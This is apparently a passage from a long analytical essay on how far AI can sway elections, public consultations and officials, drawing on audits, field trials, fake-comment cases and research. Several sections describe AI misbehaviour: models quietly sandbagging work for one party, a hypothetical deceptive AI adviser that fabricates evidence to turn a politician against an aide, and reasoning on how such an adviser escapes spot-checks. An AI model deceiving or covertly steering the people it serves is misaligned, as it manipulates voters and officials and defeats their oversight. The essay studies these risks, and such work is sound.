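Foreign governments seem to have struggled to find an audience. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that they got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts to publish over 150,000 posts on X, and more than 1,000 bots to boost them. A campaign linked to Iran published about 100 articles under invented names, mostly about US-Iran relations rather than the midterms. OpenAI's first report on influence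 operations that used its models, in 2024, covered five operations, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

All of these operations were detected. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that investigators may have quietly stopped others and may not discover some until much later. An operation that persuaded people without attracting attention would be among the least likely to appear in a public report. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University added that researchers depend on social media companies for their data. He is more worried that fakes will slowly erode trust in institutions, which would not show up in election results.

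### When both sides have the same tools

Votes lost to opposing messages, the last term in the calculation, will grow as more campaigns adopt AI. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83 per cent of strategists and consultants said they regularly used AI in their work, according to Hindustan Times. If one party gains 23,000 lasting votes from 100 million texts and the other sends 80 million equally persuasive texts, the first party's net gain is only about 4,600 votes.

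The two sides' effects may not cancel out. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved opposing voters further than the pro-Trump one did, so two equally large programmes would still have favoured Harris. A campaign that adopts a better model first could also gain votes before its rivals catch up. And the two sides' agents might run on models from the same developer. If those models were misaligned, they could help one side without openly arguing for it, by doing a slightly worse job for the other.

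Campaigns have also begun to compete over what general-purpose AI assistants tell voters. They write web pages for AI systems to read and edit the profiles that chatbots draw on. The progressive group Run for Something built CampSight, a platform that tracks what language models say about candidates and suggests ways to change it, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has published research on which sources the models cite most often.

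One person can do well in this contest if competitors are slow. In tests by the Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the website Ballot Brief in 22 per cent of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 per cent. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, explains that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, runs the site and built it with AI. He didn't need to advertise on Meta to get his text in front of voters, though the citations don't show that the site changed anyone's vote.

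### Friends, and people who already use an assistant

The calculation so far counts only the people in the conversations, but someone who changes her mind may then persuade her husband or colleagues. If each person who switches persuades 0.2 others on average, each of those persuades another 0.2, and so on, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the original number. At 0.5, the total is twice the original number. Each person would have to persuade at least one other on average for the total to keep growing until no one was left to persuade.

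None of the persuasion experiments measured this number, and it could be negative. When a voter has just switched, most of her friends probably still hold her old view, so they may persuade her to switch back. The effect of a single conversation also fades within months, which gives her little time to persuade others.

A far more capable AI might try to persuade the friends as well. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such a system could target a person, her close allies and her social media at the same time, and that she might be unable to avoid AI even if she tried. It also argues that the truth would be unlikely to win out, because people have a poor record of changing their minds when many of those they trust believe something else. If this is right, the 98 per cent who ignore a text would hear the AI's argument anyway, from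 people they know. The midterms do not test this claim, which is about what a future system could do.

The other reply to Simon and Tadepalli applies to products that people use today. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5 per cent of voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to it. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their parliamentary election in October 2025. In an American survey reported by The Standard, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot.

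Five per cent of 100 million voters would mean 5 million conversations, about three times as many as 100 million texts would produce, and the developer would not have to pay for advertising. About 67,000 switches would last if the other rates stayed the same. The share who switch might be higher, since people who ask how to vote are more likely to be undecided. It might also be lower, since only 1 per cent of the Americans surveyed called AI their most credible source of election information. An assistant that openly campaigned for one candidate would also probably lose users. The attention bottleneck mainly restricts outsiders who have to find an audience, and is much less of a limit on the developer of a popular assistant or an AI that had gained control of one.

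### What a field trial would have to measure

A randomised trial on voters who had not signed up for a study could replace most of the guesses in this calculation. In the simplest design, researchers would text a random half of a list of voters and not the other half. If 1.7 per cent replied and one in 25 of those switched, the two halves would differ by only 0.07 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 8 million people in each half and would have to find out how all of them voted.

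Waiting for replies before assigning people to groups would be more efficient. The agent could text everyone, then randomly assign those who answer to a conversation about the candidate or one about something unrelated. Comparing only these two groups leaves out the 98 per cent who never replied, so the expected difference rises to 4 points. Detecting it would take about 2,450 people in each group, or about 280,000 texts. If only a third of them answered a later survey, the trial would need about 850,000 texts, far fewer than Vector Political sent. Checking whether a third of the effect remained a month later would take nine times as many people.

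Someone other than the campaign should run the surveys, so that people do not simply give the answer they think the campaign wants. The researchers would also have to record which opposing messages people received and what each conversation cost, and run the same trial with human texters for comparison. American states keep public records of who voted, which would show whether the conversations changed turnout. Because the ballot is secret, researchers would have to rely on people's own reports of which candidate they chose.

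Researchers could test whether persuaded people persuade others by assigning whole neighbourhoods to one type of conversation or the other and then surveying residents who had never received a text. A developer could run a similar trial much more cheaply by having its assistant give random groups of users different answers to the same political questions. But the developer would then be experimenting on how its users vote, and users who agreed to take part might respond differently from the rest.

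## Influence that people do not notice as persuasion

People can change their minds without noticing any attempt to persuade them. Voters who answer a campaign's text can usually tell that someone wants their vote, but a retiree who asks an assistant to explain a pension reform may not notice if it selects facts that favour the reform. If she asks for help with a letter to her newspaper, the assistant may suggest sentences that support the reform. When she then reads an online forum, hundreds of centrally controlled accounts may make it seem that most people her age agree.

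These routes partly avoid the attention bottleneck, because she came to the assistant and the forum for her own reasons. She also has less reason to argue back. But an assistant that hides its purpose can't make dozens of claims for one side in a few minutes, as the AI in the open experiments usually did.

### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), Princeton University researchers describe an audit of 160 ChatGPT accounts in the last four days before the midterms. The account holders lived in five states with competitive Senate races. Each installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican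 side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers repeated the questions to separate the effect of memory from chance. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers under the same setting did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. These standard deviations describe the spread of ChatGPT's answers, not of people's opinions, so they do not measure how far anyone's views moved.

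The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. A user would be unlikely to notice such a slant, because she does not see the answer that ChatGPT would have given her neighbour.

Memory moved the answers for Democrats and Republicans 0.19 standard deviations apart. Like the flattery of the GPT-4o update, this could strengthen both sides' views and leave average opinion almost unchanged. But the audit also found a possible slant towards one side for everyone. On a repeated set of news questions, the average rating was −0.93 before the election and −0.92 afterwards, almost a full point towards the Democratic side. The judges were AI models, which might have their own slants, and an accurate account of a government's record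 can also favour one side.

The researchers repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election (*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have*, CITP Blog, 2026). This time they asked whom the user should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat, and did so equally often with memory on and off. The pull towards the user's own party was slightly weaker than in the first audit, at 0.08 standard deviations, and no longer statistically clear.

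ChatGPT's sources also changed. Before the vote, 78 per cent of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information, and afterwards none did. The researchers cannot tell whether ChatGPT made the new recommendations because the election was over or because they had asked in the past tense.

Whether a slanted answer leaves someone worse informed depends on what she would have read instead. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets and found that the summaries were less politically biased overall than the journalism they replaced. Someone who gives up a partisan website for such summaries may end up with a more balanced view. But if the summaries still lean slightly one way, they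 expose readers of every outlet to the same slant.

### When the operator tells the model to steer

The slants in the Princeton audit may be unintended. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested deliberate steering on 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored.

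When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of participants chose one, slightly more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. The share was 26.8 per cent with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2 per cent.

In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. The share fell to 40.7 per cent, and only 14.6 per cent of participants reported noticing any bias. Hiding the purpose reduced the effect by about half, measured against the 20 per cent expected by chance. An operator who cares about secrecy might accept the smaller effect.

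Participants could also give up their book for a dollar. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the versions with active persuasion. Most people who had decided to keep a sponsored book still wanted it.

Choosing a book is very different from taking a political position. The participants were picking one from a long list, probably without a firm favourite, and a wrong choice would have mattered little. A voter who asks about an obscure ballot measure may be in a similar situation, but one who has opposed a pension reform for years is not.

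### Suggestions while a person writes

A writing assistant can influence someone who never asks it for information. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set to argue that social media is good, and others used one set to argue that it is bad. The assistant shifted both the opinions in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

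A later study in *Science Advances*, with about 2,500 participants, extended this to political subjects. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that the researchers gave the assistant left-wing positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right-wing positions on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Participants' views moved towards the assistant's position whether it was left-wing or right-wing.

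The researchers warned participants about the bias before or after the task. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, said "nothing helped". A writer who knows that an assistant is biased may still not know which of her sentences she would have written differently without it.

The suggestions also had more influence than similar ones presented as static text, which suggests that information alone does not explain the effect. People may become more attached to an argument once they have put it in their own post. Or a suggestion may arrive just as the writer is thinking of what to say next and keep her from reaching her own objection.

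Writers can still delete suggestions, and someone with strong views about the death penalty probably deletes many. The researchers also chose the subject participants wrote about. Most people rarely write about politics, so an assistant that helps with work emails would have few chances to suggest a political argument.

The effect also extends to readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, and studies how this changes readers' perceptions of writers and their opinions. Suppose an assistant makes many lukewarm posts about the pension reform sound slightly more enthusiastic. Readers may overestimate public support, even if every account belongs to a real person and no writer has changed her mind.

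### Eight weeks with a covertly arguing chatbot

Laboratory studies of hidden influence often last for a single task. An eight-week field experiment with 3,160 participants, published in November 2026, came closer to everyday use of an assistant. Covert argument by the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

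The researchers conclude that survey experiments overstate the risk. These experiments guarantee that politics comes up, whereas an assistant's users may never mention it. Multiplying the effect of an open conversation by an assistant's number of users would therefore greatly overestimate what covert argument could achieve.

An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to measure. If researchers split 3,160 people into two equal groups and asked each person one question at the end, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 0.07, twice the size of the effect. Asking the same question beforehand as well would reduce the margin to about 0.04, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two answers. Even then, an estimate of 0.034 would be compatible with no effect or with one more than twice as large. Combining measures of several attitudes per person could narrow that range.

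The average also depends on how often the topic arises. Suppose it came up for one participant in ten, and covert argument moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations and the rest not at all. The average would be 0.034, even though covert argument worked almost as well as an open conversation when the topic came up. If the topic came up for everyone, the same average would mean that covert argument hardly worked.

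If covert argument is weak because today's models do it clumsily, a more capable AI could have a much larger effect. Greater skill would help less if the problem is that people seldom discuss politics with an assistant. The AI could raise the subject itself, but people would soon notice if it kept bringing up a topic such as pensions.

In the e-book experiment, where every participant had come to talk about books, concealment cut the effect by only about half. This hints that a lack of opportunities may explain part of the tenfold gap. The evidence is weak, because steering a choice of book may be much easier to hide than political argument.

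### When a one-point shift could matter

A developer with hundreds of millions of users might not need a large effect. In a hypothetical referendum, half of the 100 million voters use the same assistant. If these users' attitudes follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint of the scale, and everyone above the midpoint votes yes, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would carry about 1.4 per cent of them across the midpoint. This would switch about 680,000 votes and change the margin by about 1.4 percentage points. By comparison, the 100 million campaign texts in the earlier calculation gained about 23,000 lasting votes.

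Opinions on a divisive issue often gather at the two ends of the scale, which would leave fewer people near the middle to switch. The shift would also have to last until the vote. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 models found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the AI stopped its covert influence a month before the referendum and the effect faded at the same rate, about 245,000 to 285,000 of the 680,000 votes would remain.

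An operator could avoid this loss by continuing until voting day, but fading would still limit how much the effect could grow over several years. Suppose each month of use adds the same amount, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. After two months the total is 1.4 times one month's contribution. With unlimited use it approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times, which is a fifth more than the two-month total. On these assumptions, an effect of 0.034 after eight weeks would never rise much above 0.04. It could grow further if repeated exposure made people's new views more durable, but a study of single conversations can't show whether that happens.

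The influence must also favour the same side throughout. Unintended slants may not, since they can differ between users, as in the Princeton audit, or change over time. A 2024 Centre for Policy Studies study, mentioned by UNN, reported a left-leaning bias in 23 of 24 AI platforms. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites later work that found a small drift to the right in the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often when companies released new models. An operator who wanted a particular result could keep the slant consistent, but would then be running a deliberate campaign that an employee or auditor might expose.

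Rival assistants can also reduce the effect. If one assistant with 60 per cent of users argues for yes, and others with the remaining 40 per cent argue equally well for no, the net effect is a fifth of what it would be if they all argued for yes. Neutral rivals would not cancel the effect, though a user who asked two assistants the same question might notice that their answers differed.

Competition may offer less protection against unintended slants than against a secret campaign by one company, whose rivals would have no reason to join in. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests, which combined 3,916 templates with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways. All the models showed very similar biases on the vast majority of issues. A user who compared two such assistants could mistake their shared slant for confirmation.

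So an effect of about one point could matter, but mainly in close contests. If only 40 per cent of voters supported the pension reform, the system would need to shift average attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations to produce a majority. Even if every voter used the assistant, its average effect would have to be more than seven times the measured effect of covert argument.

### How a swarm could fake agreement

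An operator that can't control a popular assistant could try to change what people think others believe. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science, describe a new way to do this. The 22 authors include Bostrom, and Rand, who helped to run the chatbot experiments on presidential candidates. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that does five things:

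1. **It maintains persistent identities and memory.** An account that claims to be a retired bus driver tells the same life story in March as in January.
2. **It coordinates towards shared objectives while varying tone and content.** The bus driver worries about his grandchildren's taxes, and a "nurse" praises the early-retirement exemption, but both support the reform.
3. **It adapts in real time** to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply.
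4. **It operates with minimal human oversight.** Nobody has to write or schedule each post.
5. **It can deploy across platforms**, so the same campaign can appear on a video site, a local forum and a social network.

Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated a script to make content look popular. A swarm could hold conversations and join a community months before trying to influence it. The definition of a swarm includes several parts of the strong claim, including joint action and learning from responses, but does not require anything close to superintelligence.

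Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence. People do this partly to fit in and partly because agreement is often useful information. If a hundred neighbours independently conclude that a bridge is unsafe and say so online, it is sensible to stay off it. But if one person controls all hundred accounts, their agreement is no better evidence than one opinion.

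Even partly correlated errors can make a group's average much less accurate. Suppose 100 people each estimate a quantity with a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, for example because everyone read the same posts, the average has a typical error of about 5 points, and the 100 people provide only as much information as about four independent ones.

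A swarm may need few accounts to fake a majority, because most readers of a forum never post. If 300 of the 1,000 residents who comment on the pension reform support it, a swarm that adds 600 supportive accounts would raise apparent support from 30 to 56 per cent. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm could also post the same opinion in communities that normally disagree, so that support seems to come from both parties.

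A false majority would be less convincing where people have better evidence of what others think. A retiree whose friends all dislike the reform may conclude that the forum is unusual, and a published poll could show that support is still at 30 per cent. A false majority should therefore work best on small or new issues that few people discuss with friends and no pollster has asked about.

Adapting, as the definition requires, involves the same statistical problem as testing messages on chatbot users. Schroeder and colleagues think a swarm could run millions of tiny experiments and spread the winning messages at machine speed. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, they add that even these systems cannot improve without measurable feedback. Social media supplies plenty of likes and replies, but an angry post can collect both without changing anyone's view. A swarm that learned from them could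 become very good at attracting attention without getting any better at winning support for the pension reform.

### What swarms have done so far

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that most of the harms they describe are predictions, and they expect the outcome to depend on whether platforms reward coordinated messages. The harms include fabricated majorities, mass harassment that drives critics out of public life, and doubts about courts and election bodies that could make an emergency government more acceptable.

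They also describe older operations that did take place, including a Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran with human staff in 2016. Only 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of the campaign's weakness to the cost and slow pace of human work, which AI could overcome. But AI would not necessarily help such campaigns reach more people, as the foreign operations in the 2026 midterms suggest.

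Undisclosed AI accounts have taken part in political and moral debates on Reddit. Unknown researchers used them in a field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where members invite others to challenge their opinions, and stopped after an ethical backlash. Reddit then allowed the moderators to release the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses these comments to examine how the accounts presented identities and signalled authority. An analysis of comments can reveal such tactics but cannot measure how much they influenced readers.

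Large groups of agents can also coordinate, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Neither case involved a swarm that met all five conditions and changed public opinion.

Propagandists may already be using one predicted tactic, which is to plant invented stories in the text used to train language models. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects this text. If developers train on it, an assistant that the propagandists do not control can repeat the stories in its answers.

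Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a more innocent way to exploit the same reliance on public web pages. A candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots did not recognise the election he was running in, so he arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia.

A swarm might affect politics even if nobody believed its posts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome being exposed, because people who learn that much of a debate was fake may stop trusting the rest. Supporters of the pension reform could then dismiss real retirees as bots, and some of those retirees might stop posting.

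Measuring these effects directly would mean placing fake accounts among real people without telling them, the practice that caused the backlash on Reddit. Schroeder and colleagues propose simulations in which AI agents interact on artificial social networks. These could help test ways of detecting swarms, but an estimate of how many people would change their minds would depend on how closely the simulated people resembled real ones.

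## Steering lobbying and decision-makers

The fifth premise of the strong claim is that influence reaches lobbying and policy. Changing a policy can require influencing far fewer people than shifting public opinion does. In June 2025, for example, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have phased down gas heaters. The rules would have passed if two of the members who voted against them had supported them.

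But with so few people to persuade, an AI can't rely on its average effect, as a campaign that talks with a million voters can. Suppose each of the seven opponents had one chance in 25 of switching after a conversation, the rate assumed earlier for voters. If their choices were independent, the chance that at least two would switch is about 3 per cent. If each had one chance in four, it would be about 56 per cent. To steer a board, an AI must therefore be good at persuading particular people, who have usually heard the arguments already and have staff, allies and careers to think about.

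A highly capable AI could try to change what decision-makers believe the public wants, or it could become an adviser they trust. There is evidence about fake public demand, but the case for AI advisers is mostly based on argument and scenarios.

### Fake comments before chatbots

US federal agencies usually have to publish a draft of a rule and invite comments before adopting it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did this for its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) describes bots that commented in the names of dead people and of living people who knew nothing about it.

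*AI and Political Lobbying*, a January 2023 essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier on the blog Schneier on Security, mentions at least a million automatically drafted comments on the FCC's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules. In a 2021 report, New York's attorney general put the number of fake comments at nearly 18 million out of more than 22 million. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fakes, in favour of repeal, and one college student submitted more than 7.7 million against it. The FCC repealed the rules that December, but its majority had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, so the fake comments probably had little effect on the decision.

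Other agencies had the same problem. Straight Arrow's *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs* describes a 2017 Wall Street Journal investigation that found thousands of comments to federal agencies in the names of people who were dead, did not exist or had never written them. Most agencies the newspaper contacted kept such comments on file or left it to the people named to ask about removing them.

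In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on plans to restrict disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses. The health department judged 76 per cent of them fraudulent and excluded them, according to *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026). Of the valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported the plans. If every fraudulent response opposed them, a simple count would have shown about 19 per cent support. An ordinary script could have produced almost all the fakes, since they answered multiple-choice questions, although press reports blamed "AI robots".

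### AI-written letters to legislators

Language models make it easy to write many different letters. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether American state legislators would treat such letters as real. Students wrote letters on six issues, from both the left and the right, and the researchers used these to prompt GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to write more. They sent about 32,400 emails to more than 7,100 legislators, randomly choosing who received human letters and who received AI ones.

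Legislators' offices replied to 17.3 per cent of the letters written by people and 15.4 per cent of those written by GPT-3. An operator could get the same number of replies by sending about 12 per cent more AI letters, and today's models write far better than GPT-3. But a reply shows only that someone in the office thought the letter deserved an answer, not that the legislator read it or changed a vote.

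### The Southern California campaign

The best-documented recent case is the Los Angeles vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) shows from public records that more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board usually receives only a handful of comments on an item. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

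Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent an email and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Other signs of trouble included an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several messages sent under different names from a single CiviClick address.

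Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, suggested that people had forgotten sending the emails. He denied that AI wrote them, but said other clients were using the company's AI tool. He also said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people. If all the emails were genuine, about 4 per cent of those people took part, which is plausible for a campaign that lets people send a prepared message with little effort. So it remains unproven that most of the emails were fake or that AI wrote any of them.

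The emails' influence on the vote is also uncertain. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said it in a sponsored article, where he had reason to boast. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which carried an earlier version of the story, lists other pressures. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and an appeals court had already struck down a gas ban in Berkeley. Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. The vote was so close that any one of these pressures could have been enough. The board then sent the proposals back to a committee, so they could still pass.

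People elsewhere have made similar complaints. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the people named had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten residents disowned emails opposing clean air rules that had been sent in their names through another platform, Speak4. They called the messages "forged", according to the opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have asked the attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles campaign. In all these cases, the strongest evidence is that people's names were used without their consent, which campaigns were doing long before they had AI.

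### How officials discount mass messages

Federal agencies have good reason to ignore the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of each distinct argument matters instead. Both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, and they think a large number of comments can hide the few that contain useful information.

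The totals have also been unreliable. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this on one proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed overhaul of federal grants when the true number was just over 164,000.

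Software can help officials judge comments by their content rather than their number. For *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* (2026), Marcum and Haddad had a language model read about 51,000 of the comments on the grants proposal and record the position and concerns in each. A separate step grouped letters with nearly identical wording, which made up about 16 per cent of the total. An AI could avoid this grouping by varying its wording. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that CiviClick advertises a message generator with "auto-randomizing" text. But if 20,000 reworded letters raised the same concern, the model would still record that concern in each, and an agency that cares about distinct arguments would need to answer it only once.

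Elected politicians have more reason to care how many letters they receive, because each one may represent a vote. They also judge letters partly by the effort behind them. One reader of Sanders and Schneier's essay recalled a rule of thumb from advocacy training that an emailed form letter is worth ten petition signatures and an individually written letter is worth ten form letters. If so, an AI that rewrites a form letter in 20,000 different ways makes each copy look ten times as valuable, with almost no effort. This should work only until politicians notice that individual letters no longer take much effort to produce. They may then give less weight to letters people wrote themselves, and rely more on polls, public meetings and people they know.

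Small local bodies are probably the most exposed, because a board that normally receives a handful of comments may have no staff or software to check 20,000. Federal agencies have received floods of comments before.

An AI with many users could distort lobbying without faking anything. In the pension example, it would find early retirees who are already angry about the clause by pooling what it learns from its conversations. It could then tell each of them about the vote and offer to help with a letter to their member of parliament. The letters would come from real constituents with genuine grievances, so they would pass a check of names and addresses. The distortion would come from the AI's choice of whom to alert, because it could leave out everyone who likes the clause.

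### Finding the people who matter

Sanders and Schneier consider floods of messages only the beginning. In their essay on Schneier on Security, they imagine an AI that studies public records of votes, speeches and donations to find the weakest points in the policymaking system. For a bill on corporate tax, it would concentrate on undecided members of the committee in charge, then turn to members of the majority party as a vote of the whole chamber approached. It might also find a legislator whom the party's leaders listen to but who is so little known that few lobbyists compete for her attention. It could then work out which group influences her public positions, estimate the donation needed to win that group over, and show its members advertisements at the right moment.

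Experienced human lobbyists already do much of this. Sanders and Schneier worry about how quickly and cheaply an AI could do it. Lobbying firms tend to work in one state because laws and procedures differ so much, whereas an AI could follow every bill in every state. They mention a research project that had already automated part of the work by having a language model summarise bills in Congress and compare each one with a company's description of its business. If a bill seemed relevant, the model drafted a letter asking its sponsor for changes.

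Writing a lobbying letter is now easy, but finding the right person to target is still hard. Public records show how a legislator voted, but often not why. The AI also cannot test its messages in controlled trials, as it could with voters, because these need thousands of people per message and Congress has 535 voting members. It would need detailed knowledge of individuals, much of which people share only with those they trust.

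Sanders and Schneier concede in the essay that the best strategy still needs money and insiders with access to legislators. They therefore expect AI lobbying to make powerful institutions more powerful, even if it also benefits some groups that could never afford a lobbyist. In a follow-up, Schneier on Security's *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, they describe the AI as a tool that people direct, like a hired lobbyist. They therefore propose old remedies, such as limits on donations, disclosure of who pays for lobbying, and more direct contact between representatives and constituents. They don't address an AI that lobbies for its own goals.

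### An adviser who is usually right

An official may already have an AI assistant open on her computer, whereas a lobbyist has to get into her office. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that officials will believe a highly capable AI because it has usually been right and because those who ignore it will do worse than those who listen. On this view, people are wrong to imagine AI persuasion as the work of a salesman.

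The post describes a busy politician whose AI wants her to distrust a longtime aide. She once dismissed the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then tells her that the aide is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, other evidence seems to support this, and it looks independent, but all of it traces back to the same AI. Her chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work. A think tank report that the AI fabricated describes his foreign policy advice as poor. Emails from constituents, some of them synthetic, demand action on the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

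The argument requires only an AI with limited powers of persuasion. According to the post, the AI could probably persuade most people of "slightly crazy" claims, such as the one about the aide, but probably could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The post also deliberately assumes a bad case, in which the AI is trying to deceive, different AIs may collude and nobody has taken precautions.

An AI's record of good advice is weaker evidence of its honesty than it seems. Suppose it gives a politician 500 pieces of advice a year, and she independently checks one in 20. If it lies to her once, she has a 5 per cent chance of catching the lie. She can use the other 499 answers to judge how accurate the AI is when it has no reason to deceive her, but they are very little help in predicting what it does when it has a reason.

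Deceiving many officials is riskier than deceiving one. If the AI tells one lie to each of 50 politicians, and each has about a 5 per cent chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent. This assumes that their checks are independent, which they would not be if all the politicians asked the same AI. A politician who did catch a lie might also take it for an ordinary mistake. Access to many officials therefore helps a deceptive adviser only if it can prevent them from having independent sources of information.

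The post expects the victim of a lie to speak up, but argues that his protest will be one argument against many. To show how long false beliefs can last, it cites tobacco executives who maintained that smoking was safe. But the executives had a strong financial interest in that belief, so their example is better evidence that people believe what benefits them than that they believe whatever a trusted source tells them. A politician has a reason to ask questions before dropping a loyal aide, because losing the aide would hurt her. She has much less reason to question a summary of an obscure amendment, so it would be easier to mislead her there.

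### How officials already use AI

Governments have adopted AI quickly. According to the LessWrong post, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in January 2026 that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The post also states, without giving figures, that large fractions of legislative staff use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates. Sanders and Schneier write that, years earlier, a Massachusetts state representative used ChatGPT to draft a bill regulating AI. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI tools for a second opinion.

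These examples show that officials have access to AI and that some consult it, but they don't show that any official decided differently because of what an AI said. An assistant that summarizes a 300-page bill may still have influence, since a busy legislator might never learn about a clause the summary leaves out.

### "Superhuman Politicking"

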